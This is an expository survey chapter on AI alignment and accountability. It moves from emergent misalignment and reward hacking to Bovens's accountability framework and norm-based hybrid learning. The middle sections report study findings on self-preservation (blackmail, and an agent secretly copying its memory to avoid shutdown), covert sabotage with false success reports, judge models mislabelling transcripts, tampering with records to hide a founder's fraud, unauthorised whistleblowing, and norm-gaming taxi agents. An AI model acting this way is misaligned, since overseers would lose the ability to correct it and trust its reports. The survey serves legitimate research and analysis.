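Training can also give a system a goal that fits all the training examples but differs from the intended goal in other situations. One cause is that people value some things only as means. For example, people might rate a full cup of coffee at the bedroom door 9 and a delivered cup 10, although the first matters only as a means to the second. If a robot treats these ratings as rewards that it collects at every step until delivery ends the task, it will earn more by standing outside the door than by going in. *Misalignment from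 Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple constructed example, even a slight confusion of means and ends in the learned reward can produce severe misalignment.

If developers fine-tune a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, it may start to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when they presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, so the difference must have come from the code's apparent purpose.

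The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. But a model that has become worse at answering may also give harmful answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore count only changes that appear outside the subject of the training and do not reflect a loss of capability. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, the shift is

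Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so a shift of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. A model that deceived on half of the prompts before and on 71% afterwards would have a shift of about 0.42.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Fine-tuning on harmless answers to the same prompts had almost no effect. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so part of its shift may be due to reduced capability. Qwen may have shifted so little because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its network. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

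Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes it to a persona-like pattern of internal activity that the model already had. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches wholesale to an evil persona. They found that the fine-tuned model behaved worse on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and "evilness". Changing the format of the training data but not its content reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. Both groups traced the effect to features of the model before fine-tuning,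 but they disagree about whether one remedy would work for every dataset.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the criticism that training on narrow data is an unrealistic substitute for full training. An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 came closer to ordinary practice. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat and also began to fake compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. The misbehavior spread much less when the training instructions said that cheating was allowed, and more when they strictly forbade it. As with the security course, the model learned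 different lessons from the same act depending on what the context implied about it.

### Power and shutdown

A system has no reason to accept shutdown if its objective omits people's wish to stay in control. The robot cannot do housework while it is off, so preventing shutdown helps it with housework, as it would with almost any other goal. Gaining money or access helps in the same way. In the off-switch game, the robot had a reason to let the man stop it only because it was uncertain what he wanted. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* therefore treats resistance to shutdown as an alignment problem.

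Lynch and colleagues reported in 2025 that models from across the industry would blackmail a user in a simulated scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on this test. But Lynch and colleagues add that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7%.

Lynch and colleagues' 2026 simulations include an agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that was instructed to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. It copied its memory files to a public site, and when the operator asked it to remove them, it made a secret copy. The researchers do not report how often this happened. The transcript does not show whether the model had a goal that required it to keep running or was continuing a familiar kind of story about machines that fear shutdown, but an operator would have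 to deal with the secret copy in either case.

### Deception

Either of two mismatches can lead to deception. If the reward depends on what overseers see, training favours whatever looks right to them, as with the false log entries. If the system pursues something its overseers would prevent, it is more likely to succeed by hiding it from them.

Lynch and colleagues tested the second route with an agent working for a fictional alignment project. The agent had objected on welfare grounds to the team's planned change to a model, but the project lead had overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it did so secretly. In one run, it disabled the change, reported a routine success, and admitted what it had done only when questioned directly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs,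 although many blocked or altered the work openly.

In a second experiment, models read 18 transcripts and judged whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had complied with an operator's instruction. Claude had refused in every transcript. The researchers varied what they told the judges about how the labels would be used, and called each model 90 times under each condition.

| Stated use of the labels | Wrong answers, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong answers, Claude Opus 4.8 |
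|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" transcripts discourage such behaviour in future models | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" transcripts discourage such behaviour in future models | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have influenced the answers. Stricter definitions of the labels greatly reduced errors. An option to decline also helped, but several Claude models still gave wrong answers, up to 26.7% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 was wrong in only 11.1% of calls in the first condition, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important, so comparing the companies on these results is unfair.

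Many people would sympathise with these judges, since the refusals concerned mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems. Whether the judges were misaligned therefore depends on what they were supposed to be aligned with. They departed from their instructions to protect something that may well be good. But they could have declined the task, and the false labels they returned gave their developers a wrong record of what happened.

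### Serving some people at others' expense

The last concern arises on the principals axis. The people who build, buy or instruct a system shape its objective, but the people it affects may have no say. A capable system can then harm everyone else efficiently while doing what its user wants, and the user would see no fault in its objective.

Lynch and colleagues simulated a founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000 from its account. He asked an AI agent on his laptop to send investors a final figure and then tidy up the records. The researchers counted how often each of 13 models altered company records in a way that could hide evidence against him. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

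Serving the other side can also go wrong. In one run, GPT-5.5 first helped the founder, then found stronger evidence of fraud and used his laptop to warn the investors after he had told it to stop. If it had been mistaken about him, it would have disclosed an innocent man's private records. Lynch and colleagues point out that the published guidelines of OpenAI and Anthropic recommend refusing in such a case, which avoids helping the fraud and leaves the decision to people.

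Researchers may have neglected this concern. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly tested whether agents would act against their company, but seldom tested how they would behave when the company's interests conflicted with the law.

### Whether contrived tests overstate the risk

Most of this evidence comes from situations that researchers invented, often after many attempts to make something go wrong. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, the two companies stressed that their 2025 tests of each other's models were artificial and did not accurately reflect behaviour in commercial products. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned. Lynch and colleagues say that they deliberately searched for failures and tailored scenarios to particular models, so their rates cannot be used to rank models. In a chess task, cheating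 fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the goal was to show one's ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess algorithms. Some of the original cheating may have come from a reasonable reading of an unclear request.

This is a good reason not to read the percentages as forecasts. A rate of 50% in a test with planted opportunities means that the model took half of them. If one ordinary task in a thousand offered such an opportunity, the same model would cheat on one task in 2,000. That would be rare for any one user, but an agent that handled a million tasks a day would cheat on 500 of them.

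Anthropic argues that simulated high-stakes tests are likely to catch behaviour that seldom appears in ordinary testing before release. Artificial tests can also understate the risk, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, as the blackmail result suggests. The evidence is mixed. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated no less in runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty. In the sabotage test, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced such a suspicion in 12 of 20 runs and secretly interfered in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8.

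Some failures have also occurred outside tests. Lynch and colleagues describe a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, who rejected an autonomous agent's proposed change. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reverse the decision.

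## What accountability asks of a system

The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer was badly misaligned, but its operator's anonymity was a separate problem. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, used an invented human identity and that its operator could not be identified. A better-behaved agent run the same way would not have attacked him, but if it had done something else he objected to, he would have had no better chance of getting an answer from its operator.

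### An actor, a forum and consequences

Many researchers who write about accountability in AI borrow their definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted a way to establish whether European Union officials answered to anyone. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

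When a minister reports to parliament on a failed policy, parliament is the forum. Its members can ask whether the report is complete, condemn the policy and call for the minister to resign. They might do none of these things, but Bovens thinks consequences must be possible, because otherwise the minister would only be supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone, yet they are often very effective in securing redress.

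Different forums ask different questions. A court asks whether conduct was lawful, an auditor may ask how money was spent, and a medical tribunal asks whether a doctor met professional standards. O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) consider the forum too narrow a model and add others, including a "bazaar" in which accountability grows out of ground-level exchanges. The bazaar model suits a household robot fairly well. A daughter who asks the robot why her father has no coffee lacks a court's authority, but she can switch it off or send it back.

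People also use "accountable" as a word of praise. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) separates accountability as a virtue, roughly a willingness to act openly, fairly and responsively, from accountability as a mechanism, the arrangement between actor and forum. An official can have either without the other. He may be secretive and unfair even if parliament questions him every week, or he may behave well when nobody has the power to question him.

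Value alignment resembles accountability as a virtue. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attempt to encode that virtue directly into a model. Showing that a system is aligned therefore does not show that the system, or anyone behind it, answers to a forum.

Transparency helps a forum but is not the same as accountability, because published information may never reach anyone who will ask questions about it. The information may also not show whether a system was used fairly. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, gives the example of a computerised lottery with a rule everyone understands, which is to pick one entry at random. An operator could run the program a million times and announce the draw that a friend won, and nobody could detect this from the published rule.

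Responsibility is a broader idea. A judge has a duty to instruct the jury, but as Kroll points out, that duty does not by itself make the judge answerable to anyone. People often confuse responsibility with liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Liability is a debt to someone who has suffered harm, and it can exist where accountability is weak. In 1996, a software fault made the first Ariane 5 rocket veer off course and destroy itself, causing direct losses of about $370 million. The European Space Agency was clearly liable for the cost, but the inquiry spread responsibility across programmers, designers, testers and managers, and nobody held any individual or part of the team directly responsible.

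### What an account contains

Bovens requires the actor to explain and justify its conduct, and accepts that different forums will want different information. Arnold and colleagues are more specific, naming four things that people consider when they judge an act: intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals (what the actor could have done instead, or would have done in other circumstances). Their main example is someone opening the valve of a fire hydrant. Information about these four things would also answer the daughter's question about the coffee the robot left in the kitchen.

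| Element | Opening the hydrant | Leaving the coffee in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | To release water | To keep the man from drinking coffee this morning |
| Reasons | To put out a fire and save a house | Coffee could spoil his blood test at ten |
| Norms | People should help in a fire, but should save water in a drought | He goes without coffee on test days |
| Counterfactuals | On an ordinary day, the valve would have stayed shut | With no test, he would have had his coffee |

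Intentions matter partly because they help people decide which consequences to attribute to the actor. An open hydrant affects the street, the houses, any children playing nearby and the water table, and the person who opened it may have had only some of these in mind. Norms are more varied than rules. Some are like taboos, which people must not break, while others are aspirations that people can fulfil to different degrees. Helping a child who has fallen in the street is basic kindness, and finding homes for hundreds of refugee families goes far beyond it.

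Behaviour alone can be a poor guide to the norm behind it. One visitor calls a nurse for a patient in pain, and another rushes over to hold the patient's hand. They act differently but follow the same norm.

Arnold and colleagues also imagine a system that has learned to connect the words "standing in line" with what people in queues do. Someone who asks it for an account might want to know how it learned to queue, why it is queueing now (to get a ticket) or how queues work. The learned connection would help answer the first question at most.

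"Value alignment, value misalignment and the accountability of autonomous systems" argues that people should be able to correct a system while it is acting as well as afterwards, because mistakes can compound. Suppose a robot says that it is opening a hydrant because it has seen smoke. A neighbour can tell it that the smoke comes from a barbecue, and the robot can close the valve before the street floods. A review the following week might improve the robot's later behaviour, but it would come too late to prevent the flood.

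In Bovens's terms, much of this is control, because accountability looks back at what an actor has done. He admits the boundary is thin. Parliamentary committees can make ministers explain their position before they leave for a meeting in Brussels, and may force them to change it if the explanation is unconvincing. A robot that states its intention before acting gives people a similar opportunity if it waits for a reply. Medsker and Virmani (2026) warn in *The accountability vacuum* that autonomous systems act faster than people can intervene, a problem Summer Yue had with her email agent.

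### From good behaviour to accountability

Arnold and colleagues do not set out their argument in steps, but one can reconstruct it as follows:

1. People can hold a system to account for an act only if it can supply its intention, its reasons, the norms that applied and the alternatives.
2. A system trained only to reproduce behaviour has none of these in a form that people can examine and change.
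3. People therefore cannot hold such a system to account.
4. Its behaviour may nevertheless fit human values.
5. Therefore aligned behaviour is not enough for accountability.

People do not always need all four elements, and the system does not always have to supply them. Lottery players, for example, need evidence that the program drew once, from all the entries, but nobody needs to know its intentions. Kroll notes that useful explanations are selective, giving the right people what they need to know at a suitable level of detail.

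Sometimes the explanation also has to come from outside the model. In another of Kroll's examples, models that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Doctors objected because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had been automatically sending these patients to intensive care, where better treatment improved their chances, so asthma looked protective in the records. The pattern was real, but people needed their knowledge of medicine and the hospital's rules to explain it.

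A weaker premise is easier to defend, namely that if an act involved a choice, a forum will usually need some of the four elements, and someone must be able to supply them. The designers cannot always do this, because a system that learns will make choices they did not foresee, and because they are unlikely to be present when the daughter asks about the coffee.

Whether a system trained on behaviour lacks these elements depends on the system. A robot that copies the man's movements can report only those movements. A robot trained by inverse reinforcement learning can report more than Arnold and colleagues suggest. If it has estimated the man's reward function and knows the odds of a spill, it can report that walking slowly with the coffee scored higher than walking fast, and that it would have walked fast if the penalty for a spill had been much smaller. These are counterfactuals, and they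 include a reason of sorts. But the robot cannot tell whether the penalty reflects a stained carpet, a scalded hand or a rule against hurrying with hot drinks, so it still cannot cite a norm, and the daughter would learn little about why spills matter.

Language models are a harder case for the argument. They learn from text in which people constantly explain themselves, and they can produce all four elements on request. If an account is only a statement that a system can produce, they can give one, true or not. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues argue that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers rather than processes the forum cannot observe. They therefore treat a model's stated rationale as useful evidence of its priorities, even if the model composed it after choosing.

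Forums often treat people this way, but people who give a reason also commit themselves to it. If a son says he withheld the coffee because of a blood test, his sister can expect him to do the same before the next test and to bring coffee on other days. A model's stated reason creates no such expectation unless something makes the model act on it later. In the *Follow the Norm* experiments, changing the system prompt was enough to suppress or bring out a pattern of self-interested justification.

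Even if language models are a counterexample to the second premise, the conclusion still holds on Bovens's definition, because accountability also requires a forum with the power to question and judge. A robot that behaved perfectly would not be accountable if nobody in the house was allowed to question it. The explicit norms that Arnold and colleagues favour as a remedy would give a forum something to inspect, but they would not create the forum. Kroll makes the same point about records, which do little for accountability if everyone ignores them.

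### People do not know all their reasons either

People often act without knowing why. Kroll observes that nobody can demand a full causal explanation of an official's behaviour, and that an explanation in terms of neurons would be too complex to mean anything. So it may seem unfair to demand reasons from machines.

It would be unfair to demand more of machines than of people, but people have to do more than repeat their past decisions. An official who refuses a building permit has to give a reason that the applicant can dispute, for example that the building is too tall, though he doesn't have to know how his brain produced the decision. If the applicant shows that the height limit no longer applies, the official can reverse the decision and treat the next applicant differently. A system that only reproduces past refusals cannot be corrected this way. It will keep refusing tall buildings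 until someone retrains it with new examples, and even then nobody can be sure what it has learned from them.

### Who can answer

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum would object to the idea of holding a system to account at all. In 1996 she warned that reliance on computers was eroding accountability, and Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, of whom she is one, apply her analysis to machine learning. She identified four barriers:

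- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to find who is to blame.
- Bugs: developers present errors as inevitable, so nobody seems to be at fault.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and stop looking for a responsible person.
- Ownership without liability: companies own software but disclaim responsibility for the harm it does.

On her account, people deserve blame for harm when they caused it through faulty action. A computer, like a bullet, can be part of the cause but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues therefore criticise the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" for drawing attention away from developers, owners and operators. Kroll co-wrote an article with that title, but he similarly treats machines as things that people keep records about, and holds that whoever answers for them must be a moral agent, either a person or an organisation.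 Medsker and Virmani object to the word "autonomous" for a related reason. When an agent deletes a company's database, calling its behaviour autonomous hides the fact that people chose its permissions and authorised its use.

Bovens's definition gives them some support, since it requires that the actor be able to face consequences. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) has a responsible party answer for the AI and regards better future behaviour as the purpose of any sanction. Retraining a robot may well improve its behaviour, but it is a sanction only for someone who would rather avoid it. As far as anyone can tell, that is the company that pays for the retraining.

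Much of this disagreement comes from confusing being accountable with supporting accountability. A system would itself be accountable if it owed a forum an account and could face consequences. It supports accountability if it gives a forum the records and explanations needed to hold people to account. Nissenbaum and Kroll deny only that machines can themselves be accountable. Arnold and colleagues write as though the system itself answers to the forum, but their argument still applies if a company answers instead. If a robot gives a man the wrong tablets and its maker cannot find out why, the maker can apologise and pay, but it cannot explain what happened or show that it has fixed the fault.

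*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes research into whether software could take a more active part in accountability, with agents that give accounts, demand them from other agents and use the exchange to improve. Current agents fall well short of this. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes cases in which agents acted directly against their owners' interests, destroying files or using up computing resources in endless loops. People around the agents often assumed the owner was responsible, but the agents did not reliably behave as if they were accountable to the owner. They tried to satisfy competing cues from the people and things around them.

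### A system that rarely has anything to explain

Someone might accept all this and still doubt that it matters, because a well-aligned system would seldom do anything that needed explaining. In the 1930s and 1940s, Herman Finer and Carl Friedrich had a related dispute in public administration. Finer held that civil servants' first duty was to obey the government of the day, whereas Friedrich wanted them to respond to people's commonly felt needs and wants. A well-aligned system would resemble Friedrich's ideal official, and people might understandably see little need to question such an official.

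Scrutiny also has drawbacks. Bovens reports a worry that officials under constant examination get better at satisfying their forums without getting better at their work, much as a model can learn to satisfy a measure without getting better at the task. Trivial actions don't need a full account.

But people cannot know in advance that a system is well aligned, and questioning it is one way to find out. They also question acts that were right. The robot may have been right to withhold the coffee before the blood test, but the daughter could not tell that from an empty bedside table. People also disagree about what is right. Two loan applicants may have incompatible ideas of fairness, so no lender's system could satisfy both. Kroll argues that people who cannot agree on a rule in advance may still agree on a procedure for deciding particular cases. The applicant who loses can then use that procedure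 to complain, and has a reason to accept the result.

### Four combinations

In the table below, a case counts as accountable if some forum can question a person or organisation about the system's conduct, judge the answers and impose consequences.

| | Accountable | Not accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | A video surveillance system whose developers answered to an ethics board | A lottery program that draws fairly but leaves no evidence that the operator ran it only once |
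| Misaligned | Models that researchers deliberately trained to break norms, in a study they had to defend to reviewers | The OpenClaw agent that attacked a maintainer while its operator stayed hidden |

The surveillance system comes from a study that Kun quotes. The project team considered the ethics board's questions between meetings and carried some of them into later projects. The system belongs in the top row only if the finished version did what the board had found acceptable.

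The deliberately misaligned models come from *Follow the Norm*. The researchers took short rules about fairness and cheating that originated on Reddit, generated reversed versions, and fine-tuned three models on each set. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas, including some in which a personal assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. The models trained on reversed rules tended to justify their choices by self-interest, and the researchers traced the wording of these justifications to the training data. They could explain what they had done to the models and why, and the conference could have rejected their paper.

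Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues used earlier research and interviews with 27 AI professionals to draw up 20 questions for detecting conditions that make accountability impossible. When they applied the questions to the OpenClaw agent, they found 17 of the 20 conditions. The only actor anyone could identify was the agent itself, which could not be sued or punished.

There are examples of every combination of alignment and accountability, so neither guarantees the other, but accountability can improve alignment over time. Kun expects a forum's judgement to lead to changes in the system, and Bovens notes that actors who expect criticism often adjust their conduct beforehand. The lottery's operator has no such incentive, because the players couldn't tell if he started choosing the winners.

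## Writing norms down: the hybrid approach

Arnold and colleagues proposed a hybrid approach, in which a machine still learns from rewards but stays within norms that people can read and change. Their paper describes the approach in little more than a page, so most of the detail comes from later work by the same group and others.

### A condition and a duty

In the simplest version, a norm has a condition C, which states when the norm applies, and a duty. The duty names an action or a state of affairs and marks it as obligatory (O), permitted (P) or forbidden (F). For a household robot that looks after an elderly man, one norm might be:

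test_today → F(serve_coffee)

This one-line norm applies throughout every test day, whichever room the robot is in. A norm can also be merely prudent. For example, Arnold and colleagues suggest one that steers a learner away from a cliff, so that it doesn't have to fall to discover the danger.

Norms of this kind concern only the present moment. Duties that extend over time take the form G(C → O, P or F of φ′), where G is the "always" operator of linear temporal logic and φ′ can be any formula in that logic. The care robot's consent norm has roughly this form. A planning program translates the formula into a small automaton, which runs alongside the environment and stores the information the norm requires.

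The learner still has a reward function, but it maximises reward only among the actions that satisfy the norms as fully as possible. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a 3-by-3 grid that has two goals. The goal in the upper left corner is easier to reach and may pay more, but going there is immoral for some reason. The norm is:

true → ¬atLocation(agent, upperLeft)

The condition "true" means that the norm always applies. Suppose that the agent starts in the lower left corner, that each move costs 1, and that the goals are worth 20 (upper left) and 10 (upper right):

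- upper left: 20 − 2 = 18
- upper right: 10 − 4 = 6

An ordinary learner goes to the upper left corner. If a norm forbids that corner, the upper right becomes the best remaining option. A penalty of more than 12 for entering the upper left would have the same effect, but if someone later raised that corner's reward to 50, the penalty would have to exceed 42, while the norm would still work unchanged.

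The grid makes the task look easier than it is, because a machine would find it much easier to detect whether it is in the upper left corner than whether it is humiliating a patient.

### Inferring norms from behaviour

Designers need not write every norm themselves. Arnold and colleagues mention methods that turn spoken instructions into temporal logic, and they also expect machines to learn norms by observation. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, worked out a way to do the latter. Their program looks for a formula that explains recorded behaviour:

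1. It proposes a candidate, such as "never enter the study" (G ¬study).
2. It calculates the candidate's violation cost, which is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from the record for the rest to satisfy the formula. Later steps count for less.
3. It calculates the same cost for an agent that acts at random, and subtracts this from the demonstrator's cost.
4. It counts the symbols in the formula, because shorter formulas are easier to understand.

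Suppose a cleaner enters the study on 2 of 100 steps, and a robot moving at random would enter it on 10. If we ignore the discount for later steps, the candidate norm scores 2 − 10 = −8, and lower scores are better. A simple true-or-false test would reject the norm because of the two lapses. The comparison with random behaviour removes empty formulas such as "always, something is true", which nobody can violate and therefore score 0.

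The program keeps every formula that no other formula beats on both fit and length. It searches by genetic programming, which alters and recombines earlier formulas to produce new ones.

The method still cannot distinguish a norm from a habit. If a man drinks coffee at eight every morning, the formula "at eight, coffee" fits his behaviour well and a random agent would seldom satisfy it, but he has no duty to drink coffee. Someone has to read the formula and decide whether it states an obligation, which would be much harder to do from a table of estimated rewards.

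Kasenberg and colleagues then tested the method on demonstrators that had no norms. In each of 50 trials, they gave every cell of a 4-by-4 grid a random reward and computed the best policy for those rewards. The demonstrator followed this policy for 30 runs of 30 steps, although one move in five went in an unintended direction. The program inferred candidate norms from these runs, and a planner then followed each norm for another 30 runs. In many cases, the planner earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator.

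They compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. The inferred formula could reproduce the demonstrator's conduct, which is encouraging for prediction. But the formula was not the demonstrator's reason for acting, since the demonstrator was only maximising numbers, and this is awkward for accountability.

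They also concede that searching through formulas is slow and that no one has solved how to do it efficiently. This weakens their comparison with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They ran IRL on the consent norm and reported that it failed, but they say only that norm inference could find the norm in principle and would take a long time. A faster method existed, but it works only for formulas that can be checked within a fixed number of steps. The consent norm can't be checked this way, because a person may wait any length of time before withdrawing consent.

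### When norms conflict

A machine with several norms sometimes cannot keep them all. Standard deontic logic handles this badly, because two obligations that cannot both be met imply that everything is obligatory. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) instead let the agent suspend any norm for a step, with a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. They illustrate the method with a vacuum-cleaning robot that has four norms.

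| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

Suppose a woman is talking as she walks towards a room with something harmful on the floor. Interrupting her for one step carries a penalty of 5, and an injury, if also counted for one step, carries a penalty of 40,000. The robot should therefore interrupt whenever the chance of injury is above 5/40,000, or one in 8,000. Afterwards it could cite both norms and their weights, and she could object that it had ranked them wrongly.

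Weights also allow trade-offs that many people would reject. If the discount factor is 0.99, a floor that stays dirty forever carries a total penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The robot would therefore accept a risk of almost one in 400 of a one-step injury to avoid a permanently dirty floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz also describe a stricter scheme, in which norms have ranks and weights matter only within a rank, but in the vacuum example weights alone determine the robot's choices. The penalty depends on how long a violation lasts, which they later acknowledged is probably wrong for real moral norms. A brief injury can be worse than prolonged rudeness for reasons unrelated to duration.

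Someone also has to choose the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, estimated them from the choices a demonstrator makes when its norms conflict. In a test on a 3-by-3 grid, the agent starts in the lower left corner and should spend its time in the upper left cell but avoid the cell in between. The more weight it gives to avoiding that cell, the longer the detour it takes, and with enough weight it gives up on the upper left cell altogether. The program also had to consider two false norms, the opposites of the real ones.

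| True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Learned weights | Learned policy matched the demonstrator's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 | Yes |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | Yes |
| 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | Yes |
| 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | Not in every cell |

In the first row, the program inferred that the demonstrator cared twice as much about the good cell as about the bad one, when the demonstrator cared about both equally. This error made no difference on that grid, but it could lead to a wrong choice in a new conflict. More varied demonstrations would give more accurate weights.

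Scale is a more serious obstacle. At each step the agent can keep or suspend each norm, which gives 16 combinations for four norms and more than a billion for 30. Kasenberg and Scheutz say this makes their approach impractical for real systems.

### Laws written, manners learned

Designers can keep the list of written norms short by writing only the most important ones and having a model learn the rest. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) divides norms into mandatory rules of safety and law, which designers write, and social norms, which a model learns from data. If the agent chooses an action that the written rules forbid, the system carries out the nearest permitted action instead. The agent can break social norms, but doing so lowers its reputation, a number w between 0 and 1. The system multiplies positive rewards by w and negative rewards by 2 − w, so a lower reputation makes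 rewards smaller and penalties larger.

Reputation drops immediately and recovers slowly. In a toy example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 100, and the social norm is to keep off the grass. The table shows how the value of three routes depends on how many well-behaved steps it takes to restore a lost reputation.

| Steps to recover | Most grass | Less grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|---|
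| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

If forgiveness comes quickly, the agent can cut across the grass early and be back in good standing by the time it collects the reward. The polite route becomes the best one only when forgiveness takes at least nine steps. Like the rule against theft in ShopWorld, a social norm in this system therefore still depends on a penalty that the designer has to set high enough.

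The main test was a busy junction in a traffic simulator. The written rules were a speed limit and the right of way, and the learned norms concerned how sharply drivers speed up and slow down. The reward encouraged the agent to cross as fast as possible.

| Driver | Time steps to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 217–225 | Stopped to let another vehicle pass |
| Both kinds of norm | about 225 | Waited about as long as the human drivers |
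| Written rules only | about 150 | Accelerated abruptly to avoid waiting |
| Learned norms only | about 160 | Crossed without stopping |

A statistical test found no significant difference between the agent with both kinds of norm and the simulated drivers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the "human" data came from the same traffic model that enforced the safety rules, and the agent matched it only after two settings with faster forgiveness had failed. The comparison between the agents is more informative because it showed that neither kind of norm was enough alone.

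The division limits accountability because people cannot inspect the learned half of the norms. Varys and colleagues accept this, but argue that the written norms are in greater need of explanation. An injured cyclist would probably agree, but many complaints about machines concern conduct that is legal but inconsiderate. The system also handles such conduct poorly, because it allows anything that appears in the data and breaks no written rule.

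### Exceptions and how to exploit them

Real norms have exceptions, and people disagree about them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, presents a design in which a learning agent has a supervisor made up of models of the people and organisations with a stake in its behaviour. The design takes its names from Pinocchio and his adviser, Jiminy Cricket.

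Suppose a self-driving taxi has stopped on the road, where stopping is forbidden. The taxi company's model contains the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which would justify an exception. The law enforcement model contains the counterargument that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the company's argument. The norm therefore applies, and the supervisor reports a violation. An investigator could later read the same arguments to see why.

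The agent learns to predict the reward and the violations that each action will bring. If a customer is waiting near a parking space and the speed limit is 50 km/h, the predictions might be as follows.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest reward, so it drives at 50. Arnold and colleagues proposed this rule in 2017. It can be too strict, because an agent following it will give up any amount of reward to avoid a tiny risk of a violation. Alcaraz therefore offers a variant with a margin of tolerance, which someone has to set.

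In a simulated town with three norms, the agent learned within two million steps to deliver its passenger without violations. It earned 77 of the 79 points possible without breaking a norm. It could not earn the other two because it could not tell exactly when morning ended.

In a second version of the town, the agent earned the maximum, but in a way nobody had intended. The norms allowed speeding when the taxi was running late with a passenger in the evening. Once delay before the pickup was no longer penalized, the agent waited until evening to collect its passenger and then sped. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. He also gives the example of a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it lingers at a stop to pick up more passengers.

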